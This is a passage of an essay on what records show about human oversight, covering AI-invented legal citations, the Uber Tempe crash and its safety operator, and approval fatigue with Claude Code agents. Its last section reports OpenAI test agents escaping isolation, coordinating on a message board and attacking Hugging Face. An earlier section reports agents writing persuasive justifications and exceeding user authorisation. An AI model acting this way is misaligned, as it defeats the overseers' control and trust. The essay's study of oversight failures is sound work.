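Two years later, the High Court of England and Wales considered two similar cases together. Sharp (2025) gave the court's judgment in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first case, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five non-existent cases while representing a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. The council's solicitor could not find them and wrote to the law centre that had instructed her. In a reply drafted by Forey, the law centre dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

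Forey denied using AI. She said the citations came from her own list of cases, but she had deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice, so the court could not examine it. She later suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges noticed that one passage used the American spelling "emphasized", unlike her letters, which suggested AI use but did not prove it. They thought that either she had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but they did not decide which.

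Whether Forey reviewed the citations does not depend on where they came from. She could have checked the cases on the National Archives website or in a law library, and she plainly had not. Her lawyers argued that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them, comparing the citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right product inside. Sharp answered that this "entirely misses the point". Even if the principles were sound, nobody had checked the cases cited for them.

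The second case involved a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had copied it into a witness statement without verifying it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted or did not support the argument. One fake decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the case. Sharp took this as a sign that the solicitor had not known the citations were fake, since a deliberate deception of that kind "was always going to fail".

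Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The law centre had never checked its barristers' citations, and its supervising solicitor had responded inadequately when the council warned him. Sharp referred him to his regulator and asked the barristers' regulator to examine Forey's supervision. Forey said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate. In future hearings of this kind, courts may ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners took practical steps to prevent such errors.

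The fake cases proved that a team had missed a check, but ordinary records were still needed to decide who was at fault. The email about "cosmetic errors" had gone out under a paralegal's name, and the first judge had criticised the law centre's team without knowing who wrote it. Internal emails and notes of phone calls then showed that Forey had drafted the text and the solicitor had approved it, asking only for "me" and "I" to become "we". Sharp cleared the paralegal completely.

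### What a lawyer's signature certifies

LoDuca's signature was no better as evidence of review than a Cigna doctor's click, but it had a different legal effect because of Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that she believes, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. If she made no inquiry, her signature is itself a breach of the rule.

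The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth first have to argue about what the promise of a physician's decision required. For court papers, Rule 11 settles much of that question in advance by naming the person who must inquire and setting a standard for the inquiry. A reasonable inquiry into a cited case obviously includes at least looking it up. The other side can repeat the search and has a strong incentive to do so. There is no comparable test of whether a hiring manager gave an application enough thought.

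Signers who breach the duty can be at fault in different ways. Because Castel had raised the matter himself rather than at Avianca's request, he could impose sanctions only if he found bad faith. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith, partly because LoDuca had made no inquiry at all. A poor inquiry might have been merely unreasonable. Castel distinguished an earlier case in which a junior lawyer had innocently relied on a client's signed statement and on files that looked sound. In England, contempt of court requires that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. A citation to a nonexistent case can prove the breach, but the court still needs testimony or other records to judge what the lawyer knew.

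Some court rules now specify what must be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one US state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could confirm that a case exists by finding it in a database, but she would have to read it to confirm that it is accurately cited.

### Two judges who withdrew their own orders

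Rule 11 applies to lawyers and litigants, not to judges writing orders. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI had been involved. The judges replied through the courts' administrative office (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025).

| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
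|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a securities case, 30 June | Order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, 20 July |
| Who used AI | A law school intern used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy | A law clerk used Perplexity to help draft the order |
| Step missed | Citation checks and several levels of review | Citation checks and several levels of review |
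| Change afterwards | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and stricter review | Review by a second clerk, with every cited case printed and attached |

The errors went beyond invented cases. Grassley (2025) listed complaints that Neals's opinion attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of cases. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wingate's order misquoted state law and mentioned four people who do not appear in the case. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the order also referred to a case that does not exist.

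Both judges said that staff had published an early draft before the normal review. The errors are consistent with this, but also with a poor review. A dated later draft, or a citation-checking report for one ruling and none for the other, would help show which happened. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before his court published it, although the decision was his to make.

Wingate's new procedure creates useful evidence because a clerk cannot print a non-existent case from Westlaw, a legal database. A complete set of printouts therefore shows that every cited case exists and that someone retrieved it, but not that anyone read it. A false quotation from a real case could still get through unless one of the clerks or the judge compared it with the printout.

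### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The same kind of evidence can expose missing checks outside the courts. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in it (Fortune, 2025).

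Deloitte's report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Rishniw forwarded a journalist's list of such errors to Deloitte on the department's behalf in *Urgent response requested* (2025).

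Deloitte said that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, which it described as publishing tasks, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. If so, its staff may have read real sources before the AI garbled the references. In that case, the references would prove only that nobody checked the final list. Burton Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the fake works, which fits this explanation. Another reference gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the journalist's list, Deloitte used the article to support a point about system design that had little to do with the article's argument. AI formatting is a less convincing explanation for that use of the article.

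The corrected version removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, but Deloitte said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That is plausible if the findings came from examining the IT system. Deloitte's claim also suggests that the deleted sources had contributed little to the findings.

No equivalent of Rule 11 applied to Deloitte, so the department relied on its contract. Rishniw argued that the final payment depended on a report of professional quality and asked for A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the price. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that the department later confirmed Deloitte would repay the final instalment.

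### Why a clean document proves so little

An invented source proves that a check was missing, but a document without one may also have gone unchecked, because the AI may have got every citation right. Suppose that the AI's errors are independent and that a lawyer signs AI-drafted briefs with 20 citations each without ever opening a source. The table compares her with a colleague who looks up every citation and removes the fakes.

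| Share of citations the tool invents | Unchecked briefs with at least one fake, per 1,000 | Odds that a clean brief gives in favour of the lawyer who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 878 | 8.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 182 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.02 to 1 |

A clean brief is fair evidence that someone checked it if the tool is bad, but almost no evidence if the tool is good, because 980 of the 1,000 unchecked briefs then contain no fake citation that could expose her. She behaves the same way in all three rows, so the number of fake citations could fall without any improvement in review.

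It is unclear how quickly this is happening. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates describe older tools and include other false or unsupported answers as well as invented citations, so they don't belong in the table's first column. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate of invented citations for 2026 models.

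The number of court decisions about fake citations is still rising. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the main public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gave the total as 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The software vendor Vaquill put it at 2,184 on 10 October, with 1,492 in the United States. If these counts are right, the database grew by about five cases a day in 2026, both before and after the June count.

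That does not show that lawyers' checking is getting worse, because the total also depends on how many lawyers and litigants use AI, how often it invents a source, and how often someone notices and a judge writes about it. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, says that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it did not systematically track such incidents nationally.

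Software can also catch invented citations before a lawyer files the document, which removes the evidence that nobody reviewed it. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, and both Neals and Wingate wrote that their citation-checking tools include AI. Running such a tool may be a sensible check that the cases exist, and it helps the client. But a lawyer who runs one can file a brief free of invented cases without having read any of the cases it cites.

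The errors that remain will be harder to use as evidence. In a British tax appeal that Sharp describes, a man without a lawyer used AI to prepare arguments that cited genuine cases, none of which supported his points. The tribunal had to read the cases to discover this, not just search for their names. A lawyer can also misread a case after studying it for an hour, so a wrong description does not prove that she never opened it. An organisation that still wants to catch reviewers who open nothing may have to plant fake sources itself.

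## The Tempe crash: when the overseer was filmed

An invented citation proves that a lawyer skipped a check, but there is no video of the lawyer reading. In Tempe, Arizona, a camera filmed the person overseeing a self-driving car during the 39 minutes before the car killed someone.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber was controlling the car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat at the wheel and had to watch the road and the system, and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault.

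In Baum and Laux's terms, Vasquez was a "switch", because the car drove itself unless she intervened. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, but completing a trip is not evidence that she was paying attention. This case is unusual because a camera in the cabin filmed her.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB combined the car's logs with the video to reconstruct the moments before the crash.

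| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

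The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

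The NTSB thought an attentive operator would have prevented the crash, estimating that she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an operator who braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. This calculation looks cautious, because the NTSB seems not to have accounted for a braking car covering less ground than one at full speed.

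Visibility was harder to establish. Herzberg appears on the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators found that the street looked much brighter in person than on the recording. Police recreated the scene four nights later, and an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was looking for the colleague, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how soon an operator would have noticed her. One police analysis found that Vasquez could have stopped 42.61 feet short of Herzberg, according to HuffPost. That precision is misleading because the distance depends on the reaction time assumed for the operator.

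### What the cabin camera recorded

The NTSB and the Tempe police both analysed the cabin video. The police figures below come from accounts of their report in the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) and in Courthouse News.

| | NTSB | Tempe police |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time analysed, excluding stops | 31.5 minutes | Nearly 22 minutes |
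| Share of that time with eyes off the road | 34% | Almost 7 minutes, or just under a third |
| Number of looks down | 23 in the last three minutes | 204 in 11.8 miles |
| Looked up before impact | About 1 second | Half a second |

The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier pass along the same part of Mill Avenue. At the speed limit of 45 mph, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. Most looks were much shorter. If all 204 fell within the seven minutes that the police measured, they averaged about two seconds.

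The results differ in detail, although both teams watched footage from the same camera. According to Vasquez's lawyers, a detective later gave the grand jury another figure, at least 166 looks towards her right knee. Counting looks requires a judgement about where one ends and the next begins, and the teams analysed different amounts of driving. But they agree closely on the share of time, and both found that she looked down for about five seconds shortly before the crash, which is strong evidence that she was not watching the road then.

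The video and most of the logs came from Uber, which had an interest in the outcome. Investigators could partly check the logs against Volvo's recorders, which had stored the car's movements for a few seconds around the impact, and the two were consistent. The NTSB describes no similar check of the video.

The camera also did not show Vasquez's hands or the place at the bottom of the centre console where she had put a phone before setting off.

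### Two phones

Police obtained viewing records from the streaming service Hulu. According to Gizmodo, Hulu first sent them another user's data and corrected the mistake after police asked further questions. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the correct records showed Vasquez's account had streamed the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes that night. The NTSB puts the stream between 9:16 and 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Like a view log, the records prove that a device was playing the show, but not that anyone was watching it.

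Vasquez had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she had been using a tablet on which operators noted unusual events. But the tablet's log showed that she had last touched it 19 minutes earlier, and that it had displayed nothing since then that needed a response. The log records only touches, so she could have looked at the tablet without leaving a trace, but the camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the console, below the tablet.

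Her lawyers later gave a different account in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county's chief prosecutor (Kratter and Morrison, 2022). They wrote that Vasquez was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and that her personal phone lay on the passenger seat, playing the sound through the car's speakers. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, which did not have the Hulu app. They said she was looking at it because Uber required operators to follow a constant stream of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

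The streaming record fits the lawyers' account as well as it fits the police's. The police also observed that Vasquez sometimes smirked or laughed while looking down, but this fits the lawyers' account too, because she could have been reacting to something she heard or to a message. However, the lawyers' account contradicts what she had told the NTSB about where both phones were. People can misremember after a shock, but the contradiction makes her statements weak evidence for either version.

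Better evidence was available. Kratter and Morrison say the personal phone had a gold case and the work phone a black one, and the difference is obvious in the cabin video. The NTSB describes Vasquez taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, so the colour of that phone could largely settle the question. Slack's records could also help, because if she tended to look down just after messages arrived, she was probably reading them.

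Prosecutors responded that this was an "alternative account" she could present at trial, and that they did not have to put every such theory to the grand jury. There was no trial, so no court decided which phone she was looking at. The answer would affect how much of the blame belongs to Uber, though not the finding that her eyes were off the road. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB said her *personal* phone distracted her. If she was reading work messages instead, Uber was demanding the behaviour that its ban on phone use was meant to prevent.

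### The videos that managers rarely watched

Uber's managers could easily check whether operators were watching the road by reviewing the cabin videos after each shift, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. Uber said that managers made random spot-checks, though infrequently and usually after a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a video of Vasquez before the crash.

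The managers were therefore like an inattentive reviewer of an AI's output. They had access to the videos of their operators but seldom engaged with them. Vasquez had a clean disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Neither is evidence that she watched the road. No colleague had reported her, and Uber recorded spot-checks only when they found a violation, so a clean file could mean that managers had watched all of an operator's videos and found no violation, or that they had watched none.

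The checks managers did make should have worried them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Under Uber's policy, this was grounds for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody can tell how common the problem was without knowing how many videos managers had watched. Eighteen violations in 10,000 videos would be reassuring, but 18 in 50 would suggest that the safeguard had failed.

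Even brief checks of the footage might have been enough. In the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down about once every eight seconds, so a manager who watched one of those minutes would have seen seven or eight looks. The manager could not have seen the phone but could have asked what was in the console. A check before the crash would have shown this pattern only if her earlier trips were similar, which the NTSB did not establish. Checks also take staff time, though a minute per operator is not much.

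Until the autumn of 2017, a second person also rode in the car and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The NTSB noted that a second operator could have spotted a hazard and also reminded the first operator of their duties. A colleague in the next seat could also have testified about which phone Vasquez was looking at.

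When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a new camera system. If the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. This is a large improvement because a supervisor now looks at the evidence before there is a crash. But the system's effectiveness depends heavily on how long the operator must look away to trigger it. Of the 23 looks in Vasquez's last three minutes, 16 lasted less than three seconds. An alarm set at three seconds would have missed all 16, though together they left the road unwatched for a good deal of time.

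### Looking and noticing

Each way of monitoring an overseer measures something that usually goes with attention, and each can be wrong. Some cars with driver assistance measure torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. Torque shows that a hand is on the wheel, but the driver may be reading a phone held in the other. Uber's operators had to keep their hands hovering above the wheel, so a torque sensor would have detected nothing from an operator who followed her training.

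After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of partly automated cars to develop better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better than a steering-wheel torque sensor because watching the road is mainly visual, but people can look straight at something without noticing it.

In the best-known demonstration with experts, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although an eye-tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

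If the four radiologists who noticed the gorilla also looked at it, then 16 looked at it and 12 of them missed it. A hospital could have used the eye-tracking data as proof that all 16 examined that part of the scan, but this would have been misleading for the 12 who didn't notice the gorilla.

The experiment is limited because nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, and a person searching for one thing may overlook another without being careless. An operator watching a road is supposed to look for pedestrians, so she should be less likely to miss one. The result applies better to a reviewer who checks an AI-written summary for wrong dates and overlooks an invented diagnosis, even though her eyes may have passed over every word.

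Gaze data can also make good work look careless. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists’ Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (Gommers et al., 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 breast scans with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. With the AI, they looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the areas that contained lesions, and were more accurate overall. An auditor who judged care by how much of each image a radiologist looked at would have rated them lower with the AI, even though their accuracy improved. But looking at less of the breast could be dangerous when the AI fails to mark a cancer, because the radiologist may be less likely to look there.

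Gaze is therefore much better evidence of neglect than of engagement. Vasquez could not have seen Herzberg while looking at the console. But video of her eyes on the road for those five seconds would not have proved that she noticed anyone there. A reaction, such as moving her foot to the brake as Herzberg stepped into the lane, would have been better evidence.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's office declined to prosecute Uber, according to the public-relations executive Ronn Torossian. In 2020 prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she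 completes her probation, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

The NTSB attributed the crash to more parties than the courts did. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The other factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Safety advocates criticised the decision to charge Vasquez but not her employer or others, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

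In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes what these critics feared, that the person nearest to a failed automated system will take the blame despite having limited control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

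Several facts about Tempe fit this description. Uber designed the car to delay braking and rely on the operator, without alerting her in time. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber also gave Vasquez a job that people do badly. The NTSB cites research showing that operators detect failures less well when failures are rare, so a better driving system tends to produce a less attentive overseer.

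The reply is that Vasquez had one main task and was not doing it. Elish's cases include the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to make sense of confusing instruments within minutes. Vasquez, by contrast, had an unobstructed view of the road and had trained with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians crossing in the wrong place. A 26.5-second look is hard to call a momentary lapse, and it came more than 20 minutes before any emergency. Uber had told operators not to use phones, and a poster in its garage showed a driver staring at one with the warning "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*.

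The reply is a good answer to the claim that Vasquez was blameless, but it does not justify blaming her alone. Although she could have stopped the car, Uber could have made it much less likely that a life would depend on her doing so. "One task" also slightly understates her job. Once Uber removed the second operator, she had to report unusual events on the tablet and, if her lawyers are right, keep up with Slack.

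Negligent homicide requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do in the same situation. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that prosecutors had wrongly let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of with other people monitoring automated ones. Visual Expert, a website on human vision, similarly criticises the police for ignoring evidence that supervisors of self-driving cars perform worse than ordinary drivers.

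This argument has some merit. If most of Uber's operators looked away for a third of the time, Vasquez's behaviour was typical of the job, and the main fault lay in relying on operators for safety. She fell much further below a reasonable standard if most of them watched the road. But a common practice can still be negligent, and looking away from the road for 26.5 seconds is dangerous even if every operator does it.

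Uber could have found out what its operators normally did by sampling the cabin videos. A camera had filmed Vasquez throughout the trip, so investigators could measure her inattention to a tenth of a second. They had no such record of the managers who left the videos unwatched, and Uber could not document how often those managers had checked.

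## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, for example by running commands, editing files and opening web pages. Many agents stop and ask for approval before acting, whereas the car in Tempe drove itself until the safety operator intervened. The person using an agent is often also the only person overseeing it.

### What an approval request records

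Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, proposes a command and pauses. The developer can approve the command, reject it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

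A log of this exchange can hold the text of the command, the developer's answer and the time. That looks like much better evidence than the benefits office's log line. It ties the click to the exact command on the screen, the click came before the command ran, and the developer had authority to refuse. Janssen's criterion would require most of these features. A fast approval is also weaker evidence of neglect here than it was at Cigna, because the item under review is short. A developer needs only a second or two to understand a command that lists the contents of a folder.

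Careful review is difficult partly because developers may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%. Neither post explains how the figure was calculated, so the difference could reflect safer requests, less attention or a different way of counting.

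A 97% approval rate for commands proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless. When Claude Code presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands. That may be right, but users who read both equally carefully would also reject more plans than commands, because a user can reject a plan simply because she prefers another design, and few people have preferences about how an agent lists files.

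The approval rate also leaves out actions that ran without an approval request. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. When a user clicks "don't ask again", the log records one click, but that click also covers later commands that she may never see.

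Even a developer who reads every request may rely on the agent's description, such as "this removes old test files", because it is easier to read than a long command. When Anthropic built an automated checker to approve commands in place of the user, it hid the agent's messages from the checker because an agent can generate persuasive justifications, such as a claim that the user has already given permission. In tests, the checker did worse when it could read those messages and the results of earlier commands, both of which a developer normally sees. If the description is wrong, the developer may have carefully considered a different action from the one she approved.

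*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's success verifiable only if people can check it with evidence outside the model's own account. Approval logs need such evidence too. If a log keeps the agent's summary but not the command, nobody can later tell whether the two matched.

### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic has also tested directly whether people stop an agent from taking a harmful step. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

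The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran its automated checker, auto mode, on the same commands, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the testers and auto mode rejected the same commands.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so adding a person after the checker would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. On these figures, an organisation that adds a human click to an automated check gets a second approval in its records but very little extra safety.

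Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study measured what testers approved, not what they noticed. Some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway, because the project was not theirs and they had nothing to lose. Developers working on their own code have more reason to be careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and real developers have deadlines. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular office, but it is good evidence that an approval can mean very little even when the danger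 is plainly visible.

Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. It supports the change with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and a model graded the harm.

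The checker did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as authorised, for example because the user had approved something similar before. A careless click can therefore allow one harmful command and later be mistaken for consent to another. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

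### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond tiredness within a session. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can review them, so she takes shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because as she does less of the underlying work, she loses the skill she would need to spot a mistake.

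Approving an agent's actions can also create a feedback loop, because developers of AI systems often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which make the next approval even easier. An approval log would then be misleading both as evidence that someone reviewed the actions and as evidence that the agent did well.

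This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI or from people's accounts of their own work, so the claim about lasting loss of skill is less secure than the claim about fatigue. Anthropic's experiment supports only the claim about fatigue, because it followed people through a session and not over months.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Approving an agent's actions is harder than assessing search results, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. They might adapt by overseeing the work differently instead of approving every step.

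### Watching instead of approving

There is some evidence that experienced users do this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models and compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises with experience. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve actions one at a time (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting (a switch).

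That could well be better oversight. A person may read every request when there are five important ones a day, but not when there are two hundred. Someone who watches the work as a whole is also more likely to notice mistakes that no single request contains, such as twenty commands that are each harmless but together rewrite the wrong part of a program.

The figures support this less strongly than they first appear to. The Decoder observes that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. A turn (one stretch of the agent's work) may also be longer when nothing pauses it. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, the new user interrupts once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in about 222, so the experienced user does not interrupt more often per action. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed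 from other users from the start. Users can also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as forgetting an instruction or changing their minds.

Switches also work only if a person acts before the harm is done. Someone who sees an agent slowly rewriting the wrong file can stop it and undo its changes, but even someone watching closely can't stop a command that deletes a database in half a second. A person or software therefore has to check irreversible commands before they run.

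The hardest thing to prove is that anyone watched the agent. A developer who watches an agent for an hour and rightly decides not to intervene produces the same log as a colleague who starts the task and leaves. Both had a stop button throughout, but Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

A count of interruptions cannot distinguish between the two and, like an override rate, it does not show how often stepping in was warranted. To find that out, someone has to review the agent's work afterwards and record the harmful actions that nobody stopped.

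Questions are more promising evidence, because people ask them even when nothing is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether a user seeks more information as the stakes rise. If the developer opened a changed file and asked why the agent had removed a check, the log would contain evidence of engagement even if the developer never intervened. A person who watched attentively without asking anything would still leave no evidence. Staff who learn that their employer counts questions can also ask pointless ones.

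In a session that runs without approvals, an employer could also plant a harmless step that looks dangerous and see whether the user stops it in time. Anthropic's experiment tested only people who were answering approval requests, so it doesn't show whether people watching a session would stop more than 13.6% of such steps.

### Who looked at OpenAI's agents

When thousands of agents run at once, nobody can watch each of them. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them still exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*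 (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning. It also gave them a copy of the message board, made on 20 July, with over 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time stamps for individual actions, so METR had to estimate when each action happened.

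The amount of material made human review very difficult. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The message board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would take far less time, 175 hours at ten seconds each, and a small sample would have been enough to show that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating.

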